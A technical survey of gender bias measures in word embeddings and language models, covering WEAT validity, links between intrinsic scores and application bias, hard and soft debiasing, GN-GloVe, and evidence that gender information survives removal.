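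Selection may also have raised the higher figure. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues shortened job titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those they could not shorten. In the test of names, they discarded the 20% of vectors that looked least like names, because some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words. Both steps are sensible, but they limit the results to words with one clear meaning. In the published version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan conclude that text contains "accurate imprints of our historic biases".

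The historical correlations are weaker, but the relationship between scores and employment stayed fairly constant over time. A single regression line for all decades explained 24% of the variance, and adding a separate term for each decade raised this only to 30%. As women entered more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved from the male side towards zero.

### Employment or stereotype?

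People's stereotypes about jobs partly reflect who does them, so a score that correlates with employment could be measuring either stereotypes or employment. In the preprint of their paper, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish between the two using Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd ratings. Separately, the ratings explained 66% of the variance in the Google News scores and employment explained 41%. In a regression that included both, the ratings remained a significant predictor and employment did not. Occupations that scored as more female than their workforce would suggest also tended to be rated that way.

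This is good evidence that the scores follow beliefs about jobs at least as closely as they follow employment, but weaker evidence that employment contributes nothing. Given these percentages, employment's contribution would vanish completely only if ratings and employment had a correlation of about 0.79, and regression has difficulty separating predictors that similar. Employment was also at a disadvantage because its figures are from 2015, two years after Google released the vectors.

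The 66% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, while Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.51 with ratings from the same source. Garg and colleagues used lists of gender words instead of "she" and "he", and included only occupations with census data. The choice of words therefore seems to affect the validity of the scores as well as their consistency.

### Why a correlation does not validate one word's score

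These correlations describe whole lists of words. Suppose a researcher uses a score to estimate the share of women in one occupation, and this share has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across occupations. The 95% margin of error is about 42 points in either direction with a correlation of 0.71, and still about 26 points with a correlation of 0.90.

Occupations at the extremes also account for much of the correlation. Nurses are easy to tell from mechanics, and a list with many such contrasts will produce a high correlation even if the scores hardly distinguish between occupations in the middle. If women's share of workers is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across occupations and the errors are equally large throughout, a correlation of 0.90 for the whole list falls to 0.38 among occupations in which 40% to 60% of workers are women, and a correlation of 0.71 falls to 0.20.

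Adding the same amount to every score leaves its correlation with other data unchanged, so a correlation cannot validate the sign of a score. Garg and colleagues found such an offset in their historical embeddings, where even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words in every decade. They interpret this as an additional bias against women, but it could also be partly an effect of word frequency, since "he" is more common than "she" in most text. In either case, a slightly male score for one occupation does not imply that most of its workers were men.

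The association between embedding scores and survey ratings is strong enough to detect across 230 adjectives but far too weak to classify a single word such as "gentle". Garg and colleagues count their correlation with the surveys as validation, and with 230 words even a correlation of 0.31 is highly significant. But if scores and ratings are normally distributed, at that correlation about 40% of words are above average on one measure and below average on the other. Zhang and colleagues tested the signs of scores against a list of stereotyped traits. The average kappa for the cosine-difference score was 0.17, which corresponds to the wrong sign for about 41% of words if the list is balanced. The embeddings and word lists differ, but the two results are compatible.

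### What training adds to the text

The scores may also differ from the gender associations in the text that produced them. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used RIPA to compare skip-gram vectors with the Wikipedia text behind them, stereotyped words such as "nurse" were more strongly gendered in the vectors than in the text (p < 0.001), while ordinary words showed little change on average (p = 0.84).

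Some individual words changed in ways that these averages don't show. "Housekeeper" rose from 0.13 to 0.93 on the female side, almost as large a change as for "nurse". "Architect" leaned slightly female in the corpus, at 0.06, but male in the vectors, at 0.16. Among the supposedly neutral words, the male association of "ballpark" fell from 0.25 to 0.05, and the female association of "hormonal" rose from 0.33 to 0.55.

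Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared neighbours. An invented table of associations shows how this can happen when an embedding compresses co-occurrence statistics:

| | "she" rather than "he" | "maternity" | "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| midwife | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| nanny | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a program compresses this table to one number for each row and one for each column, chosen so that their products give the best least-squares fit to the entries. The first entry for "nurse" then rises from 0.2 to 0.94. The other entries for "nurse" resemble those for the other two words, so the program gives it nearly the same association with "she" as theirs.

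The entries for "midwife" and "nanny" fall from 1.4 to 1.08, so compression does not strengthen every association. It strengthens those that are weaker than a word's other neighbours would suggest. The female association of "nurse" may be one of these, if writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when the nurse is a man. Compression could also have removed the male association of "ballpark", if that association was stronger than the word's other neighbours would suggest.

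Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation without testing it. If it is right, the amplification should shrink in embeddings with more dimensions per word, which require less compression.

### From vectors to applications

Much of the concern about gendered vectors is that programs built on them will treat people unfairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined whether embeddings with higher WEAT effect sizes produce less fair programs. They found no earlier research confirming this link, although work on removing bias from embeddings depended on it.

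"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" covers two tasks. In coreference resolution, a program decides which person a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, where the pronoun either fits or contradicts the gender stereotype of an occupation. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician, and a fair program should do equally well when the pronoun is "she". In hate speech detection, a program classifies tweets as hateful or not, and a fair program should be equally accurate for tweets about women and about men. The paper tests coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish, and the Spanish tests also cover bias against migrants.

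For each task, the study measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of true cases that it finds). It used two methods to make word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased. One deleted some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the corpus before training. The other, Attract-Repel, moved chosen words closer together or further apart afterwards. The study then trained a new program on each altered embedding, which gave hundreds of models.

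| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive correlation | none |
| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative for precision | positive for recall, with sentence deletion only |

The entry for English hate speech combines two opposite trends. A higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in recall when the embeddings had been altered with Attract-Repel, but with a smaller gap when they had been altered by deleting sentences. Even before any alteration, the choice of algorithm could reverse the program's bias. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec, although both algorithms had learned from the same tweets.

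The paper's title is stronger than these results, which include a moderate correlation in one of the main conditions. But someone using WEAT to choose a fairer embedding needs to know in advance whether it will work for their task, and they could not have predicted this from the table. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should test applications directly.

### Does matching the words restore the link?

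A weakness of the experiment is that the two kinds of test measured different stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe WinoBias as the closest possible match to WEAT because both use common career words. But WEAT's career list contains words like "salary", "office" and "corporation", while WinoBias uses occupations such as physician and secretary. The other two WEAT tests compare mathematics and science with the arts.

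Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the application tests themselves. For WinoBias, they calculated WEAT with its stereotypically male and female occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words that were unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets about one gender. They used 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias, more than twice as many as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. These are the ranges of Spearman correlations between WEAT and the gender gaps:

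| Application | Matched words | Standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, using the matched words changed the correlation from almost none to very strong for both word2vec and fastText. For hate speech, it made little difference. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful, whereas a WinoBias sentence requires a program to link an occupation with a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures.

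However, Katô and Miyao changed both the word lists in WEAT and the words they moved in the embeddings. When they calculated WEAT with the WinoBias occupations, they had moved those occupations, and similar words, towards or away from one gender. When they used the standard lists, they had moved words for subjects such as mathematics and poetry, which would probably have little effect on how the coreference program treats physicians. The high correlations therefore show that moving an occupation's vector changes both its score and the program's behaviour, a causal link that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not establish. But the correlations don't show that WEAT would correctly rank unaltered embeddings, which probably differ much less in bias.

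Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the application test with WEAT. With an embedding whose WEAT score was zero, the coreference program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. The program also learns from its own training texts, which can contain stereotypes, so it may be biased even when the vectors are neutral.

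*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisits an internal measure of gender bias in language models that had correlated strongly with bias in applications. The original researchers had calculated both from the same dataset. When the internal measure was calculated from WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). If a measure predicts an application's behaviour only when it is calculated from the application's own test data, it saves little work, because anyone with those data can test the application directly.

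### The dispute in newer language models

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared two association tests for language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Both benchmarks test whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences to less stereotypical ones, but their results often disagree. The results correlated significantly better after Zakizadeh and Pilehvar balanced the data across different components of gender stereotypes, which supports the view that some disagreements come from mismatched content. But both benchmarks measure associations inside a model, so better agreement between them does not show that either predicts how the model treats people.

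Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether language models' associations predict their decisions, using social class instead of gender. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. They then assessed invented candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Only the names on the candidates' records varied. Both parts used the same surnames, so mismatched words cannot explain any lack of a link between the associations and the decisions.

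The models associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than common surnames, by 6 to 62 points, but their decisions hardly differed between the two. For five models, the effect of an elite surname on decisions was within a margin of 0.10 standard deviations that Abdullah X had set beforehand. These five included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association, at 62 points. Only Llama 4 Maverick had a nominally significant preference for elite surnames, and its association was just 7 points.

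Across the eight models, the correlation between association and preference was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Almost every decision effect was also close to zero, which left little for an association to predict. The individual models are more informative because they show that a system can have a strong stereotype and not act on it, at least when it also has relevant evidence about each candidate. A coreference program has no such evidence when a sentence is ambiguous, which may be why associations matter more in coreference.

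### Forecasting harm and describing text

To forecast harm, a researcher needs evidence that links the score to a particular system's behaviour. The score should use the words that matter in the application. The embeddings or models compared should differ by about as much as those a developer would choose between, and the link should hold for systems that were not used to find it. The researcher also needs to know what gap remains when the score is zero. Katô and Miyao's results for coreference meet the first of these conditions but not the second, and their remaining gap of 0.1 means that a low score does not prove fairness. A high score on matched words is still a good reason to test the application, and can help a developer trace a fault that testing reveals.

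Association scores can be used to describe a body of text even if they don't predict how an application behaves. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who advise against WEAT for judging systems, still recommend it for studying texts. The evidence that supports this use is agreement with surveys or records from the same time and place, and results that hold when the word lists, documents and training run change. Comparing averages for many words is safer than interpreting single scores. Since training can amplify associations, a researcher should also compare the scores with counts from the text.

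*Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 books from 34 countries, uses both word counts and embeddings. The counts record how often an occupation appears in the same sentence as a male or female word. They are easy to interpret but can also be wrong, since a sentence in which a man goes to the doctor counts as a link between men and the occupation "doctor". Embeddings use more of the surrounding language, but their scores are harder to trace back to particular sentences. Agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

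Comparisons between languages also need a check for the effects of grammatical gender. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language ...*, a comparison of countries, translates the standard WEAT words and applies them to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that literal translation caused problems in Spanish, where almost all the nouns for both science and the arts, such as "ciencia" and "novela", are grammatically feminine. Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the researchers replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica". Without a similar correction, a difference between two countries' scores could come from the grammar of their languages.

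## Removing the gender direction from word vectors

Once researchers have a gender direction, they can remove it from a word's vector with one subtraction. Schmidt did this to every word, while Bolukbasi and colleagues left words that are gendered by definition unchanged. Their procedure, hard debiasing, became standard. The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) offers the same subtraction for the internal vectors of language models.

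### Neutralising and equalising

Hard debiasing starts from word vectors of length one and a gender direction *g*, which Bolukbasi and colleagues compute as the first principal component of their ten gender pairs. The program first *neutralises* every word on a list of neutral words. It subtracts the word's gender component and scales what is left back to length one:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

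Suppose each vector has two entries, the first is the gender component, with positive values meaning female, and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the gender component leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). With two entries, every neutral word would end up at (0, 1) or (0, −1), but vectors with 300 entries can still differ in the other 299 dimensions.

Neutralising alone does not make "nurse" equally similar to "female" and "male". For example, if "female" is (0.8, 0.6) and "male" is (0.28, 0.96), both lie on the female side, as they do in the Google News embedding. Before neutralising, "nurse" has cosines of 0.96 with "female" and 0.94 with "male". Afterwards, the cosines are 0.60 and 0.96, so "nurse" is much closer to "male" than to "female".

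The program therefore also *equalises* gender pairs. It takes the midpoint μ of the two words, removes the gender component from it to get ν, and places the two words at equal distances on either side:

$$\nu = \mu - (\mu \cdot g)\,g, \qquad \text{new vectors} = \nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

The midpoint of "female" and "male" is (0.54, 0.78), so ν is (0, 0.78) and the square root is 0.63. "Female" moves to (0.63, 0.78) and "male" to (−0.63, 0.78), and "nurse" has a cosine of 0.78 with both. If the program rescaled each word's own gender component without first centring the pair, both words would end up at the same point, (0.63, 0.78).

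The same result holds for any neutral word and any equalised pair. The words in each pair now differ only along *g*, and a neutral word has no component along *g*, so its inner products with both are equal. For the same reason, a bias score based on *g* is zero after the procedure, whatever the embedding was like before. In Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method, the DirectBias of the Google News embedding falls from 0.073 to about 0.000000002. This drop confirms that the program did the subtraction correctly, but it is not evidence that the stereotypes have gone.

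Equalising a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" also removes every difference between the two words except gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues want to remove the link between "babysit" and "grandmother", but equalising also erases the legal sense of "grandfather", which a program that predicts text needs.

### The soft variant

Soft debiasing replaces the two steps with a single linear transformation *T*, which the program applies to every word. If *W* holds all the word vectors as columns, *N* the neutral ones and *B* the gender direction, the program looks for the *T* that minimises

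$$\|(TW)^\top (TW) - W^\top W\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \|(TN)^\top (TB)\|_F^2$$

The first term sums the squared changes in the inner products between all pairs of words, and the second sums the squared gender components that remain in the neutral words. The parameter λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, nothing changes. Increasing λ removes more of the gender component from the neutral words but distorts the original similarities more.

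A large λ gives the same result as the hard method for the neutral words but not for the others, although Bolukbasi and colleagues write that the two correspond exactly. Because the neutral words point in every direction, *T* can bring the second term to zero only by reducing the gender direction to zero, which also removes the gender from "queen".

They set λ to 0.2. The same λ has less effect on a larger vocabulary, because the first term grows with the square of the number of words and the second grows only in proportion to it. If 26,377 word vectors were spread evenly over 300 dimensions, a λ of 0.2 in this formula would shrink the gender components by only about 0.1%. Their soft-debiased vectors seem to have changed more than that, so their program probably weighted the terms differently.

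A simpler way to remove part of the gender component is to subtract a fraction θ (theta) of it. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025), Sugino and Itoh did this with Japanese vectors trained on Wikipedia. A θ of 0 leaves the word unchanged and a θ of 1 neutralises it. They let the user choose a different θ for each category of words, because the subtraction changed the apparent meaning of words much more in some categories than in others. In 2020, Wang and colleagues proposed *double-hard debiasing*, which removes more than the hard method does. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), it adds a step to reduce the influence of word frequency and improves the results marginally.

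### Which words to leave alone

The hard method requires separating words that are gendered by definition from neutral ones. Gendered words are far fewer, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed those and treated everything else as neutral. They searched WordNet, a dictionary database, for words whose definitions include terms such as "female", "husband" or "girl", then went through the results by hand. They removed "mating" because the word itself isn't male or female, and "vest" because anyone can wear one, although WordNet defines it as a men's undergarment. When in doubt, they counted a word as neutral.

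Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of gender-specific words contains 218 of the 26,377 words in their reduced vocabulary. Most are obvious choices, such as "sister" and "chairman", but the list also contains "deer", "lion", "feminism", "diva", "maid" and "handyman". They call the choice of words subjective and say that users should ideally adapt the list to their application.

A linear classifier trained on the 218 words extended the list to 6,449, drawn from all 3 million entries of the Google News embedding. In cross-validation it classified well over 99% of words correctly, but labelling every word as not gendered would have scored 99.2%. Its F-score was only 0.627. If precision and recall were equal, about 37% of the words it chose would be wrong, and it would miss about 37% of the gendered words. It may well have done worse on the rest of the embedding, which consists of rarer words and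 phrases.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" on the extended list, but not "godfather". (Its absence is odd, because "godfather" is among the 218 words in Bolukbasi and colleagues' appendix.) They proposed replacing the list with a rule that uses two directions, the usual gender direction, from pairs such as "man" and "woman", and a stereotype direction, from pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". Their method neutralises a word only if its score on the stereotype direction is larger in absolute value than its score on the gender direction.

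They then counted how many strongly gendered analogies each approach preserved, where "strongly" means that the two words of a pair differ by at least 0.5 along the gender direction:

| Words left alone | Appropriate analogies preserved | Stereotyped analogies preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Extended list of 6,449 | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-direction rule | 94.9% | 36.7% |

According to these figures, the list has the opposite of its intended effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to the list rather than the subtraction, which was the same in both cases.

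But the first row is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. The extended list includes the original 218 words, so hard debiasing does not neutralise "sister", "brother", "queen", "king" or either word in most of the other pairs that crowd workers judged appropriate. "Nurse" and "surgeon" are not among the 218, and the classifier would have had to add many such words to the list for 80% of the stereotyped analogies to remain. The figures look more like the result of neutralising the listed words and leaving the others alone, though that is only a guess.

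The result in the second row is also less impressive than it seems. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their rule unsupervised, but someone has to supply the stereotyped pairs that define its second direction, and they tested the rule on analogies of the same kind. Their broader point does not depend on either row. However good the gender direction is, debiasing removes gender that belongs to a word's meaning if the word is wrongly left off the list, and it leaves the stereotype in place if the word is wrongly included.

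### Analogies and benchmarks before and after

To test hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues reran their she–he analogy generator on the altered vectors and had crowd workers rate the new top 150 pairs. The share of pairs that at least six of ten workers rated as stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. With a threshold of five workers, it fell from 25% to 9%. The number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped pairs.

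Most of this fall follows from the arithmetic. The generator ranks pairs using the direction "she" minus "he", which lies exactly along *g* after equalising. The difference between two neutralised words has no component along *g*, so the pair scores zero. "Nurse : surgeon" could not have appeared in the second list even if the two words had kept every other stereotyped association.

The second list supports this, since each of its 150 pairs contains at least one of the 218 exempt words. That includes all nine pairs with six or more votes for "stereotype", such as "hostess : bartender", "ballerina : dancer" and "maid : housekeeper". The exemption also explains some strange entries, such as "elephant : lion", where "lion" is exempt and kept its male component, while "elephant" lost any gender component it had. The workers' votes are sometimes hard to interpret too. For example, eight of ten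 accepted "suitor : takeover bid" as an appropriate analogy.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also give the example of "he is to doctor as she is to X", which returned "nurse" before hard debiasing and "physician" afterwards. Nissim and colleagues pointed out that the code prevents a query from returning "doctor", so "physician" was not chosen over it. In the altered embedding, adding "she" and subtracting "he" does not change the ranking of neutral words, so the query finds the neutral word nearest to "doctor". Unless an exempt word outranks that word, exchanging "he" and "she" would give the same answer. The procedure is meant to have this effect, but the result follows from removing the gender direction and is not a separate finding about doctors.

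The evidence that the procedure reduces indirect bias is a single example. Before the procedure, the occupations furthest towards "softball" on a line from "football" to "softball" were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Afterwards they were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". Bolukbasi and colleagues call this promising but say they have no ground truth to measure it against. The new list has more sporting occupations, but "bookkeeper" only fell from second to fourth. Later research found that neutralised words still cluster by their former gender associations.

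They also checked that the vectors were still useful. Two of the tests compare cosines with people's ratings of how similar words are, and the third consists of analogy questions with correct answers:

| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Similarity ratings (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies (MSR) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

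The scores for the full 3 million entries are higher but changed just as little. This is reassuring about damage, but the tests could hardly have come out differently, because removing one dimension out of 300 barely affects most similarities. For example, if two words each have a gender component of 0.08, the average for occupations, and a cosine of 0.50 with each other, neutralising both changes the cosine to 0.497. These benchmarks would therefore not reveal a loss that matters only for words about men and women.

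Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that the association of "computer programmer" with men might be a useful statistic in some applications. They recommend the neutral vectors anyway, because a program could amplify the stereotype.

### What the subtraction guarantees

The tests above show that hard debiasing changes the scores it is designed to change. Ethayarajh and colleagues asked whether it also removes bias in a sense that refers to the text. In their definition, a word *w* is unbiased towards a gender pair (*x*, *y*) if it has equal entries for the two words in *M*, the table of co-occurrence statistics that the embedding implicitly factorises:

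$$M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}$$

Their debiasing theorem concerns a set *S* of gender pairs (*x*, *y*). Let *B* be the span of the differences *x* − *y* for all pairs in *S*. The method subtracts from each word vector outside *S* its projection onto *B*. Multiplying the new word vectors by the old neighbour vectors then gives a table in which each of these words is unbiased towards every pair in *S*.

The proof is short. Write *x*ᶜ and *y*ᶜ for the neighbour vectors of *x* and *y*. If the vectors reproduce the table without error, then

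$$M_{w,x} - M_{w,y} = w \cdot (x^c - y^c)$$

A lemma from the same researchers' earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), implies that under certain conditions each neighbour vector is the word vector multiplied by a constant λ, the same for all words. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in soft debiasing.) Then

$$w \cdot (x^c - y^c) = \lambda\, w \cdot (x - y)$$

After the subtraction, *w* is at right angles to everything in *B*, including *x* − *y*, so the right-hand side is zero and the two entries are equal.

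Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues run it does not meet the theorem's conditions. They remove only the first principal component, while the theorem requires removing the full span. They also scale the vectors to length one first, so the vectors no longer reproduce the table. In the earlier example, "she" is (2, 0) and "he" is (1, 1). Scaling both to length one and removing the direction between them can leave a word at (0.92, 0.38). Its inner product is 1.84 with the original "she" vector and 1.30 with the original "he" vector, so its reconstructed statistics are still higher for "she".

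A researcher can fix both of these by keeping the vectors at their original lengths and removing the whole span. The other two conditions, exact reconstruction and neighbour vectors that are scaled copies of word vectors, depend on the embedding. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared the word2vec vectors of ten thousand common words with the vectors that a linear factorisation of the PMI table would give. For most words the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8, which shows a connection but is far from exact.

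The two conditions also conflict with each other. If neighbour vectors are scaled copies of word vectors, a word's entry with itself is λ‖*w*‖², which cannot be negative when λ is positive (Ethayarajh and colleagues set it to 1 in their calculations). In skip-gram with five decoys, this entry equals the word's PMI with itself minus log 5, so every word would have to occur near itself at least five times as often as by chance. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, at least a quarter of the words around each "the" would have to be "the". Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018) explain more generally in *What the Vec?* why word vectors and neighbour vectors must differ. Real PMI tables normally have negative eigenvalues, and a table made by multiplying vectors with copies of themselves cannot have any.

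The theorem is therefore an idealisation. It explains why subtracting a difference vector should reduce a word's statistical preference for one member of the pair, but not how much preference will remain in a real embedding. A researcher who still has the neighbour vectors could measure the remaining preference by multiplying the altered word vectors by them and comparing the entries for "she" and "he".

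Even in the ideal case, the guarantee covers only the pairs in *S*. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, where "unbiased" refers only to those pairs. In such a corpus, "nurse" would occur equally often near "she" and "he", adjusting for how common those two pronouns are, but it could still occur mostly near "midwife" and "maternity".

### Training gender into one coordinate

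In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) objected that hard debiasing depends on a classifier whose mistakes carry over into the vectors, and that it destroys gender information that medicine and social science may need. They proposed gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), which reserves one entry of each vector for gender during training and is designed to keep gender information out of the other entries. Users who don't want that information can delete the reserved entry.

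The program minimises a sum of three terms:

$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

*J*_G is the ordinary GloVe objective. *J*_D pushes the reserved entries of male and female words apart. *J*_E penalises neutral words for any gender component in their other entries:

$$J_E = \sum_{w \in \text{neutral}} \left( v_g \cdot w^{(a)} \right)^2$$

Here *w*⁽ᵃ⁾ is the vector without its reserved entry, and *v*_g is the difference between the two words' vectors, averaged over a set of gender pairs. The program recalculates *v*_g at the start of each pass through the data. Zhao and colleagues set both weights to 0.8. The method needs no classifier, which they present as an advantage, but it still needs lists of male, female and neutral words, which they took from WordNet definitions.

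The comparison covered three embeddings trained on Wikipedia. In one test, SemBias, the task is to pick which of four word pairs is most like "he" and "she". One pair differs in gender by definition, one reflects a stereotype and two have nothing to do with gender. Another test, the coreference task WinoBias, measures the difference in F1 score between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

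| | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gender component of occupations | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| SemBias, definitional pair chosen | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| SemBias, stereotyped pair chosen | 10.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| SemBias, definitional pair chosen, new pairs only | 57.5% | 25% | 75% |
| WinoBias gap, in points | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 |

GN-GloVe does best on SemBias, but 20 of the test's 22 definitional pairs were among the words it was trained to push apart. The fourth row covers the 40 questions that use the other two pairs. GN-GloVe is still ahead there, while hard debiasing scores 25%, the same as guessing among four pairs. The most likely reason is that the words in these two pairs were missing from the list of exempt words, so hard debiasing removed their gender along with that of the occupations. This result needs confirmation because it is based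 on only two pairs.

*On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding* (Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore, 2023) applies the SemBias questions to hard- and soft-debiased versions of three published embeddings. In GloVe, hard debiasing lowered the share of definitional pairs chosen, such as "gentleman : lady", from 83.5% to 80.9%, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found a rise. The share also fell in word2vec and FastText, and soft debiasing lowered it in all three embeddings. These drops are better evidence that debiasing damaged gender information it was supposed to keep than that bias remains, which is how Fersini and colleagues interpret them. WEAT did not reveal this problem. Its effect size for science and arts in GloVe fell from 1.06 to −0.06 after hard debiasing, which by itself would suggest that the procedure had fully succeeded.

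The coreference results are the best evidence that removing the gender direction affects more than the scores computed from it. Hard debiasing cut the WinoBias gap by about half, while the program's F1 score on ordinary text fell only from 66.5 to 66.2. GN-GloVe did no better. Its gap was 20.5 points with the reserved entry and 16.1 without it. It also requires training from scratch, which *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) describes as potentially difficult and expensive for a large corpus. Hard debiasing works on existing vectors.

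## What gender information remains after removal

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is exactly as close to "she" as to "he". It is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which also leaned female before the procedure. Bolukbasi and colleagues called such links indirect bias, but gave only one example of how removal affects them. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) measured the effect across thousands of words and concluded that removal mostly hides gender bias.

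Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), comparing each with an ordinary version. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and assigned every other word an original gender based on its projection onto "he" minus "she" in the ordinary version. They then measured how well a program could recover this original gender from the altered vectors.

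### Guessing a word's original gender

For the clustering test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female. They split these words into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by closeness and is given no information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly gendered words and used it to predict the gender of the other 4,000.

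Gonen and Goldberg also introduced the neighbour score in this paper. For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were originally male words, then correlated that count with the word's original projection score.

| Test | Google News | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, 4,000 new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
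| Neighbours and original score, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neighbours and original score, occupations | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Random guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. Hard debiasing raised the number of wrongly clustered words from 1 to 75 and the number of wrongly classified words from 70 to about 445, so most of the gender information remained. Debiasing had the largest effect on the neighbours of occupations. The original score explained 56% of the variation in their neighbour counts before debiasing and 37% afterwards.

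Clustering recovered less gender information from GN-GloVe than from hard-debiased embeddings, but classification recovered more. K-means finds the largest division in the data, so it can miss a pattern that a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled examples detects. Low clustering accuracy is weak evidence that gender information was removed.

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three gender tests from WEAT. They used first names such as "Amy" and "John" as the gender words, since both debiasing methods deal well with words like "girl" and "brother". All three associations remained significant in both embeddings. For mathematics and arts in the hard-debiased vectors, the p-value was 0.00016, or 2 of the 12,870 possible splits. The weakest result was for science and arts in the same vectors, at 0.047. These p-values show that the associations survived, but effect sizes would be needed to tell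 how much they shrank.

Using names makes a large difference. When Fersini and colleagues used pronouns in the career and family test on hard-debiased vectors, the effect size was between 0.01 and 0.03 in all three embeddings. Equalising makes the pronouns symmetric, so this test could hardly detect any association. With their lists of male and female roles, the effect sizes were still 0.74 to 0.82, down from about 1.8, perhaps because such lists include words that hard debiasing does not change.

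### Why the groups survive

Removing the gender direction hardly changes how similar most words are to one another. Let *u* and *v* be two word vectors of length one, with gender components *u*_g and *v*_g. After the program removes these components and scales the vectors back to length one, their cosine is

$$\frac{\cos(u, v) - u_g v_g}{\sqrt{(1 - u_g^2)(1 - v_g^2)}}$$

If two occupations each have the average gender component of 0.08, removing it lowers the dot product of their vectors by 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006. Even if both components are 0.2, a cosine of 0.50 falls only to 0.48.

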